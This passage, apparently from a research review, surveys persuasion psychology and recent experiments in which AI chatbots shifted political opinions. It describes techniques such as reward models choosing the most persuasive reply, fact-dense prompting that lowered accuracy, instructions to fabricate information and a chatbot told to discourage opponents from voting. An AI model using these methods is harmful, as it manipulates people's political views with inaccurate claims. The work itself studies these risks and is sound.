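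Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, later varied separately how desirable a message's claimed consequences were, how well the message supported their likelihood, and how personally involved people were. Messages were more persuasive when the consequences were more desirable, but not when their likelihood was better supported. Involvement made no difference to either result. People may therefore respond to how much they would like the consequences and pay much less attention to whether they are likely.

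However, people do have standards for judging arguments. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) asked laypeople to rank arguments by strength and explain their rankings in interviews. The participants used criteria familiar from informal logic. The Nijmegen students could probably have found the flaw in the tutorial example if asked to look for one.

### Small rewards for arguing well

Another approach is to ask whether practices that most people would consider good in an arguer help or hurt persuasion. O'Keefe did this in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), using his own meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

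| What the persuader does | Number of studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| States the conclusion in more detail | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises opposing arguments and refutes them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

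These effects are small. A correlation of 0.10 equals a difference of about 0.2 SD between the two versions of a message. But nearly all of them favour the better practice, so persuaders usually don't lose support by being clear and thorough. The bottom row is an exception, since a speaker who admits a good objection and has no answer to it does slightly worse than one who doesn't mention it.

None of this requires the argument to be sound. Someone can state a false conclusion explicitly, cite real sources for it and refute only the easiest objections. O'Keefe notes that most of the experiments on naming sources used good sources, so the benefit of naming them might not extend to poor ones.

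### Taking away the listener's replies

Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, proposed that persuasion depends less on the message than on what listeners think while receiving it. In this theory, listeners compare the message with what they already know and feel, and are persuaded by the thoughts they produce in doing so, called "cognitive responses". People who mostly think of supporting points move towards the speaker's position, while those who mostly think of objections stay where they are or move further away.

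Greenwald first showed that people can learn a message without accepting it. In one experiment, students read six arguments for American foreign aid and six against, and some memorised only one side. Soon afterwards, these students remembered an average of 3.0 of the arguments they had studied and 0.3 of the others. Yet those who had memorised the case for aid were no more favourable to it than those who had memorised the case against.

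His student Robert Love asked 68 people to read a case for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the Secretary of State, and write a one-sentence reaction after each of three paragraphs. After allowing for initial opinions, the balance of favourable and unfavourable reactions had an average correlation of 0.52 with later opinions. The number of main points people remembered had a correlation of 0.03. Petty and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how many arguments students recalled and how much they agreed.

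But Love's correlation could also arise because readers who have already been persuaded to support statehood naturally write approving reactions. To show that objections protect people from persuasion, researchers have to interfere with the objections.

In 1970, Osterhouse and Brock used distraction to make it harder for people to argue back. Students listened to a message they were likely to oppose while calling out which lights were flashing on a panel. The more the lights distracted them, the fewer counterarguments they listed afterwards, and the more they agreed with the message.

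Distracting people while they hear a message is close to a direct test of whether they give way when they have no reply, but a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock complicates the interpretation. Distraction made a message that was easy to argue against more persuasive, but made one that was hard to argue against less persuasive. Apparently distraction suppresses whatever thoughts listeners would otherwise have had, which are mainly objections when the argument is poor and mainly agreement when it is good. Losing the ability to reply therefore helps a persuader only when the listener would otherwise have objected.

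Researchers usually counted counterarguments after the message ended, so they may have missed objections that distracted people thought of and then forgot. *Distraction, counterarguing and the internalization of attitude change* (Romer, 1979) is one of the papers that re-examined whether disrupted counterarguing explains the effect of distraction.

The flashing lights kept people from using what they knew. Someone talking to a chatbot can usually read slowly and think as much as they like, but they may not know enough to answer. A closer comparison would use a belief that people had nothing to say about in the first place.

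### Beliefs nobody has had to defend

William McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. Almost everyone in 1960s America agreed with them, and almost nobody had heard a case against them. McGuire therefore expected people to be easy to talk out of these beliefs, much as someone raised in a germ-free environment would be vulnerable to infection. His proposed remedy, which he called inoculation, was to show people weakened arguments against a belief, together with refutations, before they met the full-strength arguments.

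In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis measured agreement with truisms on a 15-point scale.

| What people read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Arguments supporting the truism, then the attack | 7.39 |
| Objections with refutations, then the attack | 10.33 |

The attack alone lowered belief by almost six points. Supporting arguments reduced that drop by less than one point, while seeing a few objections refuted reduced it by nearly four. In a companion experiment, this inoculation also worked when the later attack used different arguments from the ones people had seen refuted. The refutations must therefore have helped in some more general way than supplying answers to memorise, perhaps by making people realise that their belief needed defending.

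The fall from 12.62 to 6.64 is the best evidence in this older literature that people with no replies can give way quickly, even on something they have believed since childhood. But truisms are unusual because people agree with them strongly without caring much about them, and changing their minds about toothbrushing would not have disappointed their friends or party. McGuire chose truisms because they were undefended, which suited his study of how defences work but makes his results a poor guide to how firmly people hold their political views.

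Truisms also allow a test of the distraction theory. If distraction works by disrupting counterarguments, it should do little to help an attack on a belief that people can't defend anyway. In a 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, Tetlock found that distraction had no effect, whereas earlier refutations reduced acceptance of the attack and increased the number of counterarguments people produced. The result fits the theory, but the support is weak because the thesis's two experiments had only a hundred participants in total, too few for the absence of an effect to show much. Tests of inoculation against AI persuasion belong with the evidence on arguing back.

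### Political campaigns

Voters have usually heard the other side, and their party loyalties influence what they think of it. To measure how much difference advertising makes under these conditions, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points.

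Coppock and his colleagues found little sign that larger effects in opposite directions were cancelling out to produce this small average. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in states with and without close races.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact from real campaigns, including doorstep visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes had an effect, but it had faded by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people could not use party labels to decide.

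That exception matters for interpreting the chatbot experiments, which mostly measure opinions on individual policies. A British voter may never have thought about a particular housing proposal, and sees no party label on the screen to guide them. Campaign studies are therefore good evidence that votes for well-known candidates are hard to change, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock brings together many survey experiments on policy issues. He finds that information and arguments tend to move people on opposite sides of an issue towards the message by similar small amounts, so the two sides remain about as far apart as before. The Bayesian listeners of the previous section would behave in roughly this way if they disagreed about a policy but agreed about how strong the new evidence was.

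### The backfire effect

Coppock's finding contradicts a popular view that evidence against people's political beliefs strengthens those beliefs. The best-known support for that view came from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010). In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to say that it had. The researchers called this a backfire effect.

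In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose politically charged topics on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that reliably caused it. Andrew Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Some people may still become more certain when someone contradicts them, but counterevidence does not generally seem to strengthen beliefs.

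Correcting people's factual beliefs may not change their political attitudes. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood gave Donald Trump's supporters a fact-check of one of his 2016 speeches, the supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate but their opinion of him hardly changed.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws on much of this evidence in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are much harder to fool than we usually suppose. He argues partly from evolution. If listeners had regularly believed harmful falsehoods, they would have done better to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. So people must have ways of checking what others tell them. They compare it with what they already believe, consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate the reasons given. Mercier would therefore expect most campaign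 propaganda to fail, as it does.

Mercier also thinks that good reasons can overcome an initial refusal, and the clearest evidence comes from puzzles. In a well-known logic problem about which of four cards to turn over, most people confidently choose the wrong ones. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. Groups generally do better on such problems because a member who sees the answer can explain it to the others, and the explanation convinces them even when most were confident in a wrong answer.

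Anyone can verify the answer to a logic puzzle once they have seen it, but an argument about whether an exam raised grades can't be checked that way. The Nijmegen students overlooked a rival explanation that was printed in the text. Mercier has better evidence that people resist pressure to change their minds than that they can tell good reasons from bad ones in arguments about policy.

The small effects of advertising are also ambiguous, because a viewer who weighs an advertisement and rejects it gives the same answers afterwards as one who paid no attention. If campaigns fail mainly because people aren't paying attention, a persuader who can hold someone's attention for ten minutes and answer each objection might do considerably better. Mercier could reply that such a persuader would also give the listener more to be suspicious of. Advertising experiments can't settle this, because viewers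 can't raise objections and have them answered.

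## How far one conversation with an AI moves political views

To test how much a persuader's ability to reply matters, researchers have had thousands of people discuss politics with a chatbot for a few minutes. The conversations typically moved policy opinions by around ten points on a 0-to-100 scale, but preferences between American presidential candidates by only two or three.

### Three national elections and a ballot measure

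Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, recruited 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to discuss either the policy issue or the personal quality that the participant cared about most. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation.

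The researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to begin by acknowledging the participant's views, and to respond thoughtfully to objections. They also gave it the participant's initial rating and voting plans. The chatbot's second goal was to make people who already favoured its candidate more likely to vote, and people who favoured the other candidate less likely to vote.

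The researchers told participants only that they would be talking to an advanced AI, which was described as neutral and non-judgemental. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but that seems inconsistent with what they were told. People who believe a source is neutral have little reason to discount its claims, so the experiment may overstate the effect of an openly partisan chatbot.

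According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations moved ratings two or three points towards the chatbot's candidate. People who initially opposed that candidate moved more than supporters did, and conversations about policy had more effect than conversations about character. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Opponents and supporters moved by similar amounts on this measure.

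After the conversations, support for Harris was 3.1 points higher in the group that talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than in the group that talked to the pro-Trump one, after adjusting for people's initial support. Ordinary drift in opinion would have moved both groups in the same direction, so it cannot explain this gap. But no group had a neutral conversation for comparison, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap each chatbot produced.

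Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found much larger effects than in the American ones. Among people who did not initially support the chatbot's candidate, roughly 10% more said they would vote for that candidate afterwards. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and people who start out not choosing a candidate can only move towards that candidate. In one reply to reviewers, Lin and colleagues described the Canadian and Polish effects both as two to three times the American ones and as an order of magnitude larger. Two to three times seems closer for ratings, but the ratio for votes is about five.

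The largest effects came from Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in the week before the 2024 election. Support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. Some subgroups were small (one had 99 people), so the upper figure is uncertain.

About 84% of the American participants answered the questions again, an average of 41 days later. Roughly a third of the original effect remained, or about one point on the scale. That is a small change, but it is more than one would expect to remain after over a month of a presidential campaign if people had simply been polite to the chatbot.

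### What the reviewers doubted

The journal *Nature* published its reviewers' reports along with the researchers' replies. One reviewer pointed out that people who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI may be unusually open to new arguments. Lin and colleagues accepted this, and added that it would be a "major challenge" to get supporters of the other side to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all. They also acknowledged that their American effects were not much larger than those of advertisements. That concession fits the numbers better than Vargiu and Nai's statement that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale", at least for the presidential race. (Vargiu and Nai were themselves among the reviewers, and signed their reports.)

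Another objection was that a two-point change might mean nothing if it came from committed voters moving from 100 to 98. The researchers responded by pointing to the results for voting intentions, which suggest that some people changed sides. They have no data on actual votes because they told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid influencing the election.

The reviewer who raised the point about survey panels also worried that the researchers had run dozens of analyses, some of which would look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues first replied that they had preregistered the main analyses, then added a statistical correction. The correction changed only one conclusion, about whether strong opponents of legalising psychedelics had moved by a different amount from strong supporters.

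Vargiu and Nai asked whether it was surprising that the chatbot was polite and factual, since the researchers had told it to be. In response, the researchers included a version in the Polish experiment that was given no advice on how to persuade. This version told fewer stories but otherwise behaved in much the same way, and it was not significantly less persuasive.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested a chatbot barred from using facts and evidence. It used metaphors instead, in one message comparing Mark Carney, the Canadian Liberal leader, to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. This version was significantly less persuasive in both countries. Lin and colleagues conclude that facts can change the minds of people who don't want to hear them, contrary to theories that political loyalty makes people disregard unwelcome evidence.

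A reviewer called the instructions for this version of the chatbot "extremely lobotomizing" because they banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion as well as facts. The researchers showed that its messages still made sense and contained almost no facts. But the chatbot also did much less to anticipate objections or encourage people to think the issue through. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to something in reasoned argument, but it is less clear that they respond to the facts themselves.

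### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and an advertisement within the same experiment. They tested seven models on 19,145 people across two studies.

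In the first study, conducted in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched something unrelated. A separate set of participants talked to a chatbot that argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

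A technical fault left the minimum wage advertisement blank, so the researchers instead used a result from their own earlier study. Adjusting that result for differences between the two groups of participants lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The immigration comparison is therefore more reliable.

The second study, in November 2025, used newer models from three of the four companies. The chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. The table shows how many percentage points each persuader added to the share of people who took its side.

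| Persuader | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 | not tested |

Every chatbot was more persuasive than the advertisement. On average the chatbots added 20.3 points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. In the first study, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words and the participant 68, while a one-minute advertisement has time for perhaps 150. Campaigns choosing between the two will care only about which works better, but the experiment does not show how much of the chatbots' advantage came from conversation and how much from presenting four times as much argument.

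Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' success to recent gains in general ability. Grok 4 was tested in both studies, which allows a rough check. Claude's lead over Grok grew from about three points to seven, and GPT went from roughly level with Grok to almost four points ahead. These changes are consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but the margins of error are wide enough that they could be due to chance, and the second study included only people who disagreed with the chatbot.

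In that study, all four models were more persuasive when arguing for the more liberal position. Claude, for example, moved 26.2% of people when it argued for a policy and 11.8% when it argued against one. The difference may reflect the participants more than the models, since each person heard the case against their existing view.

### Earlier studies that found no advantage

These results reverse an earlier finding by some of the same researchers, who found no significant difference between advertisements and Claude 3.5. They also cast doubt on a finding from other experiments, including the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that telling a chatbot to focus on information makes it more persuasive. Here the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so.

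Older comparisons of AI with human persuaders also mostly found little difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covered 121 experiments and found no difference in effects on attitudes, although AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

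An average difference of zero means that people moved about as far after hearing from an AI as after hearing from a human, which could be a long way or not at all. Results also varied a lot across the seven studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of this variation to which model the researchers used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic.

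Tadepalli uses this to explain why newer models in live conversation have been more persuasive than humans, including the experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests. That is plausible, but seven studies are too few to tell three explanations apart. For example, if the studies with better models also tended to use conversations, either the model or the conversation could account for the result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

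### Persuasion by telephone

All of these conversations took place in writing. In May and June 2025, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested spoken ones by having an AI phone about 4,300 Americans. Half of the participants discussed national defence spending and the other half discussed aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*). Before the call, everyone answered three questions about each kind of spending, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

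The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes an experiment with AI calls that lasted two or three minutes and used OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, people moved towards the AI's side, more on defence than on aid to the poor.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice would be more persuasive than a female one. Overall, it was not. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but this finding came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

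The calls show that AI can persuade people without giving them text to read at their own pace. They are less useful for judging how much AI persuades, because the experiment mainly compared one caller with another.

### Famous candidates and unfamiliar policies

The next table compares the main results, including some from earlier sections. The first column of numbers gives the change in average rating on a 0 to 100 scale. The second gives the change in the share of people on the persuader's side, in percentage points. A dash means the figure is not available in that form.

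| Topic | Persuader | Study | Rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2016 | Advertisements | Coppock and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US president, 2024 | AI | Lin and colleagues | 2–3 | 1.4–2.1 |
| Canadian and Polish elections, non-supporters only | AI | Lin and colleagues | – | about 10 |
| Minimum wage | Advertisement | Chen and colleagues | – | 5.9 |
| Minimum wage | AI | Chen and colleagues | – | 13.6 |
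| College fees for immigrants | Advertisement | Chen and colleagues | – | 13.5 |
| College fees for immigrants | AI | Chen and colleagues | – | 20.3 |
| 707 political issues | AI | Hackenburg and colleagues | 9.4 | – |
| Basic income | AI | Velez and colleagues | 12 | 21 |
| Legalising psychedelics | AI | Lin and colleagues | 10–23 | – |

The basic income experiment allows a rough conversion between the two columns because it has a figure in both and used a five-point scale (on which 0.49 points is about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100), as did Chen and colleagues' study. If the same ratio held in that study, the chatbots moved ratings by about 8 points on the minimum wage and 12 on immigration, close to the *Levers* average of 9.4.

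The topic seems to matter more than the persuader. Chatbots changed the share of people supporting a candidate or policy 1.5 to 3 times as much as advertisements did. Both chatbots and advertisements changed that share at least six times as much for policies as for presidential candidates. The gap between policies and candidates is exaggerated, because the policy studies counted neutral answers as opposition. Measured by ratings instead, chatbots moved people three to six times as far on policies as on presidential candidates. The studies also used different participants, so these ratios are approximate.

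This could be partly because most of the Americans who supported the chatbot's candidate started at or near the end of the scale. But Americans who opposed that candidate had plenty of room to move and still did not move far.

The chatbot's instructions may also have made it less persuasive. With Harris supporters, the pro-Trump chatbot was instructed both to win their votes for Trump and to make them less likely to vote at all. Lin and colleagues dropped the second goal in Canada, which could explain some of the difference between the countries. They also suggest that having more than two parties might make it easier for people to switch.

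The explanation they discuss most is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a person's rating is the average of everything they have heard. One voter has heard ten things about a ballot measure and rates it 70. Another has heard two hundred things about a candidate and also gives a rating of 70. A chatbot then tells each of them two new things that point to a rating of 10. The first voter's rating drops to 60, but the second's drops only to 69.4.

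The two voters are equally willing to listen, since both gave each new fact the same weight as each old one. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that people refuse to listen, and a large one may show only that they had heard little before. Lin and colleagues also found that politically involved people moved less in all their experiments, as this explanation predicts. Involved people may also differ in other ways, such as being more attached to a party.

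The minimum wage is harder to explain this way. Americans have argued about it for decades, and the two main parties take well-known positions on it, yet a short conversation moved 13.6% of people to the chatbot's side. Perhaps people can be familiar with an issue and still know few facts about it. Changing one opinion may also have little effect on someone's choice of president because that choice combines many opinions. A Democrat who decides that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate too many jobs may still vote the same way because of their views on abortion, taxes and Donald Trump.

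## What makes an AI's conversation persuasive

If people know few facts even about familiar issues, a chatbot that supplies plenty of them should be persuasive. The best evidence comes from the *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about each participant. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 British political issues. The studies collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

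The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the persuasive effect, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
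| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |

### A conversation or a single message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversation as 41% more persuasive, although 2.94 is about 48% of the 6.1 points they report for the message. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 52%.

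As in Chen and colleagues' comparison with an advertisement, the conversation could also contain more argument, so its advantage may not have come from the AI's ability to answer objections.

A month later, the researchers asked participants in the GPT-4o experiment about the same issues again.

| | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

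The conversation kept 36% of its effect, and a second round of conversations on a wider range of issues kept 42%. Both figures are close to the third that Lin and colleagues found after 41 days. The message had a smaller effect at first but kept half of it, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. Relatively few people read the message, so the study could have missed a remaining advantage of a point or so. Still, these figures suggest that a campaign trying to change minds a month before a vote might do about as well with a leaflet written by GPT-4o as with conversations.

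### Larger models and better-trained ones

Companies first train a language model on a large amount of text, then shape its behaviour with further training, called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the number of calculations used in the first stage. The smallest model they tested moved opinions by 1.2 points. The largest open model (one that anyone can download and modify), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, moved them by more than 8. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in calculations was associated with an extra 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

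The relationship between scale and persuasiveness was clearest among open models, to which the researchers had given identical post-training. Among commercial models it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Their developers post-train them in different and mostly secret ways, which can matter more than scale. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The researchers assume that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training. If so, the changes to post-training increased persuasiveness about as much as their trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in scale.

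OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the paper and its supplement differ by a factor of four in their estimates of the compute used to train it. This uncertainty affects the trend line but not the finding that one version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the other.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Some of those conversations may have looked successful because the participant was easy to persuade, so imitating them would have taught the models little.

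Another method used a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. To build it, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the beginning of a conversation, how much the person's opinion would change by the end. In new conversations, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies to each of the participant's messages. The reward model scored every draft, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

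If someone objects that a sugar tax would hurt poor families, one draft reply might give figures on diabetes, another might tell a story about a school, and a third might concede the point and propose a rebate. The system sends the draft with the highest predicted effect on opinion. Truth and sound reasoning raise a draft's score only to the extent that they help predict persuasion.

This added 2.32 points in the open models. The smallest one in this test, Llama 3.1 8B, rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can be as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of some large systems, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was still well ahead. The small model also had help from a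 reward model, a specially trained copy of GPT-4o that chose its replies. A laptop can run Llama 3.1 8B, but copying the whole system also requires a reward model and thousands of conversations with known results to train it on.

Commercial models gained much less from the method. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less variety to choose from.

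### Personal information and rhetorical strategies

Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added 0.43 points to the AI's effect on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. To test this, the researchers gave the AI some participants' initial ratings and written explanations of their views. In later studies, they added nine details about each person, including age, party and trust in AI, and used them to train the persuader or choose its replies. An AI without this information could still respond to what participants typed, so the estimate measures only what the information added beyond what people revealed in conversation.

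The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described particular strategies. The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt and gives the average number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation in the third study.

| Strategy | Added effect, all studies | Added effect, third study | Claims, third study |
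|---|---|---|---|
| Information: present facts and evidence | 2.3 | 2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mixture: choose freely among the strategies | 1.4 | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from Parliament | 1.3 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the listener's values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
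| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points in total, and the basic prompt by 8.34. Chen and colleagues later found that similar instructions made a GPT model less persuasive, which suggests that this advantage does not hold for every model.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, the assigned strategy scored highest on average in each group, though no human checked the grades. The results may not apply to people who use stories and careful listening, because an AI has no personal experiences to share and participants may have doubted that it cared about their answers.

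### Claim density

The strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, its information density. This report calls it claim density. For example, "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count, but "everyone deserves a decent home" would not. GPT-4o found 466,769 such claims in the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

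Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect. In a separate analysis, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

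However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence may also make its messages longer, better organised or more relevant, any of which could make them more persuasive.

The slope of 0.30 also doesn't explain some of the other results. In open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which should have increased persuasion by about 0.3 points, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points. In the third study, the norms prompt produced about eight more claims than the basic prompt, which should have made it more than two points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Supplying facts probably helps, but it can't be the only thing that makes an AI persuasive.

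### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. It gave 81% of the claims more than 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the fact-checkers' average ratings. (The fact-checkers' own ratings agreed less well with each other, at 0.67.)

The table shows what happened in the third study when the researchers told commercial models to use information.

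| Model | Instructions | Claims | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| Grok 3 | Other | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
| | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

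Every model made more claims and became more persuasive but less accurate. Perhaps a model that makes 28 claims in one conversation runs out of well-established facts and starts to invent claims. The reward model also reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five points without making them significantly more or less persuasive.

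The table doesn't show whether the false claims themselves were persuasive. To find out, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than when told simply to use information, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could hardly have detected any persuasive benefit from false claims.

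Comparing across conditions is more informative. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. The first round of conversations showed an even stronger pattern against inaccurate claims, perhaps because the smallest models were bad at both facts and persuasion. The two remaining rounds showed no clear difference. None of these comparisons suggests that inaccurate claims helped, but they are correlational. Experiments in which an AI argues for a falsehood test the question more directly.

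The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the most effective methods. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI, its training, its instructions and its use of personal information. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation.

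### What a count of claims leaves out

A count of claims gives the same weight to a decisive fact and an irrelevant one. Suppose an AI argues that a city should build more homes. It could cite ten studies of what happened to rents after other cities built more, or give ten facts about the history of brickmaking. Both conversations would have the same claim density, but only the first would give much reason to build.

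Petty and colleagues objected to Chaiken's experiment because people can notice how many arguments a speaker has without judging any of them. The same objection applies to the *Levers* experiments. Participants might have weighed each fact, or they might have concluded that anyone with so many statistics must know the subject, and either would produce the same slope.

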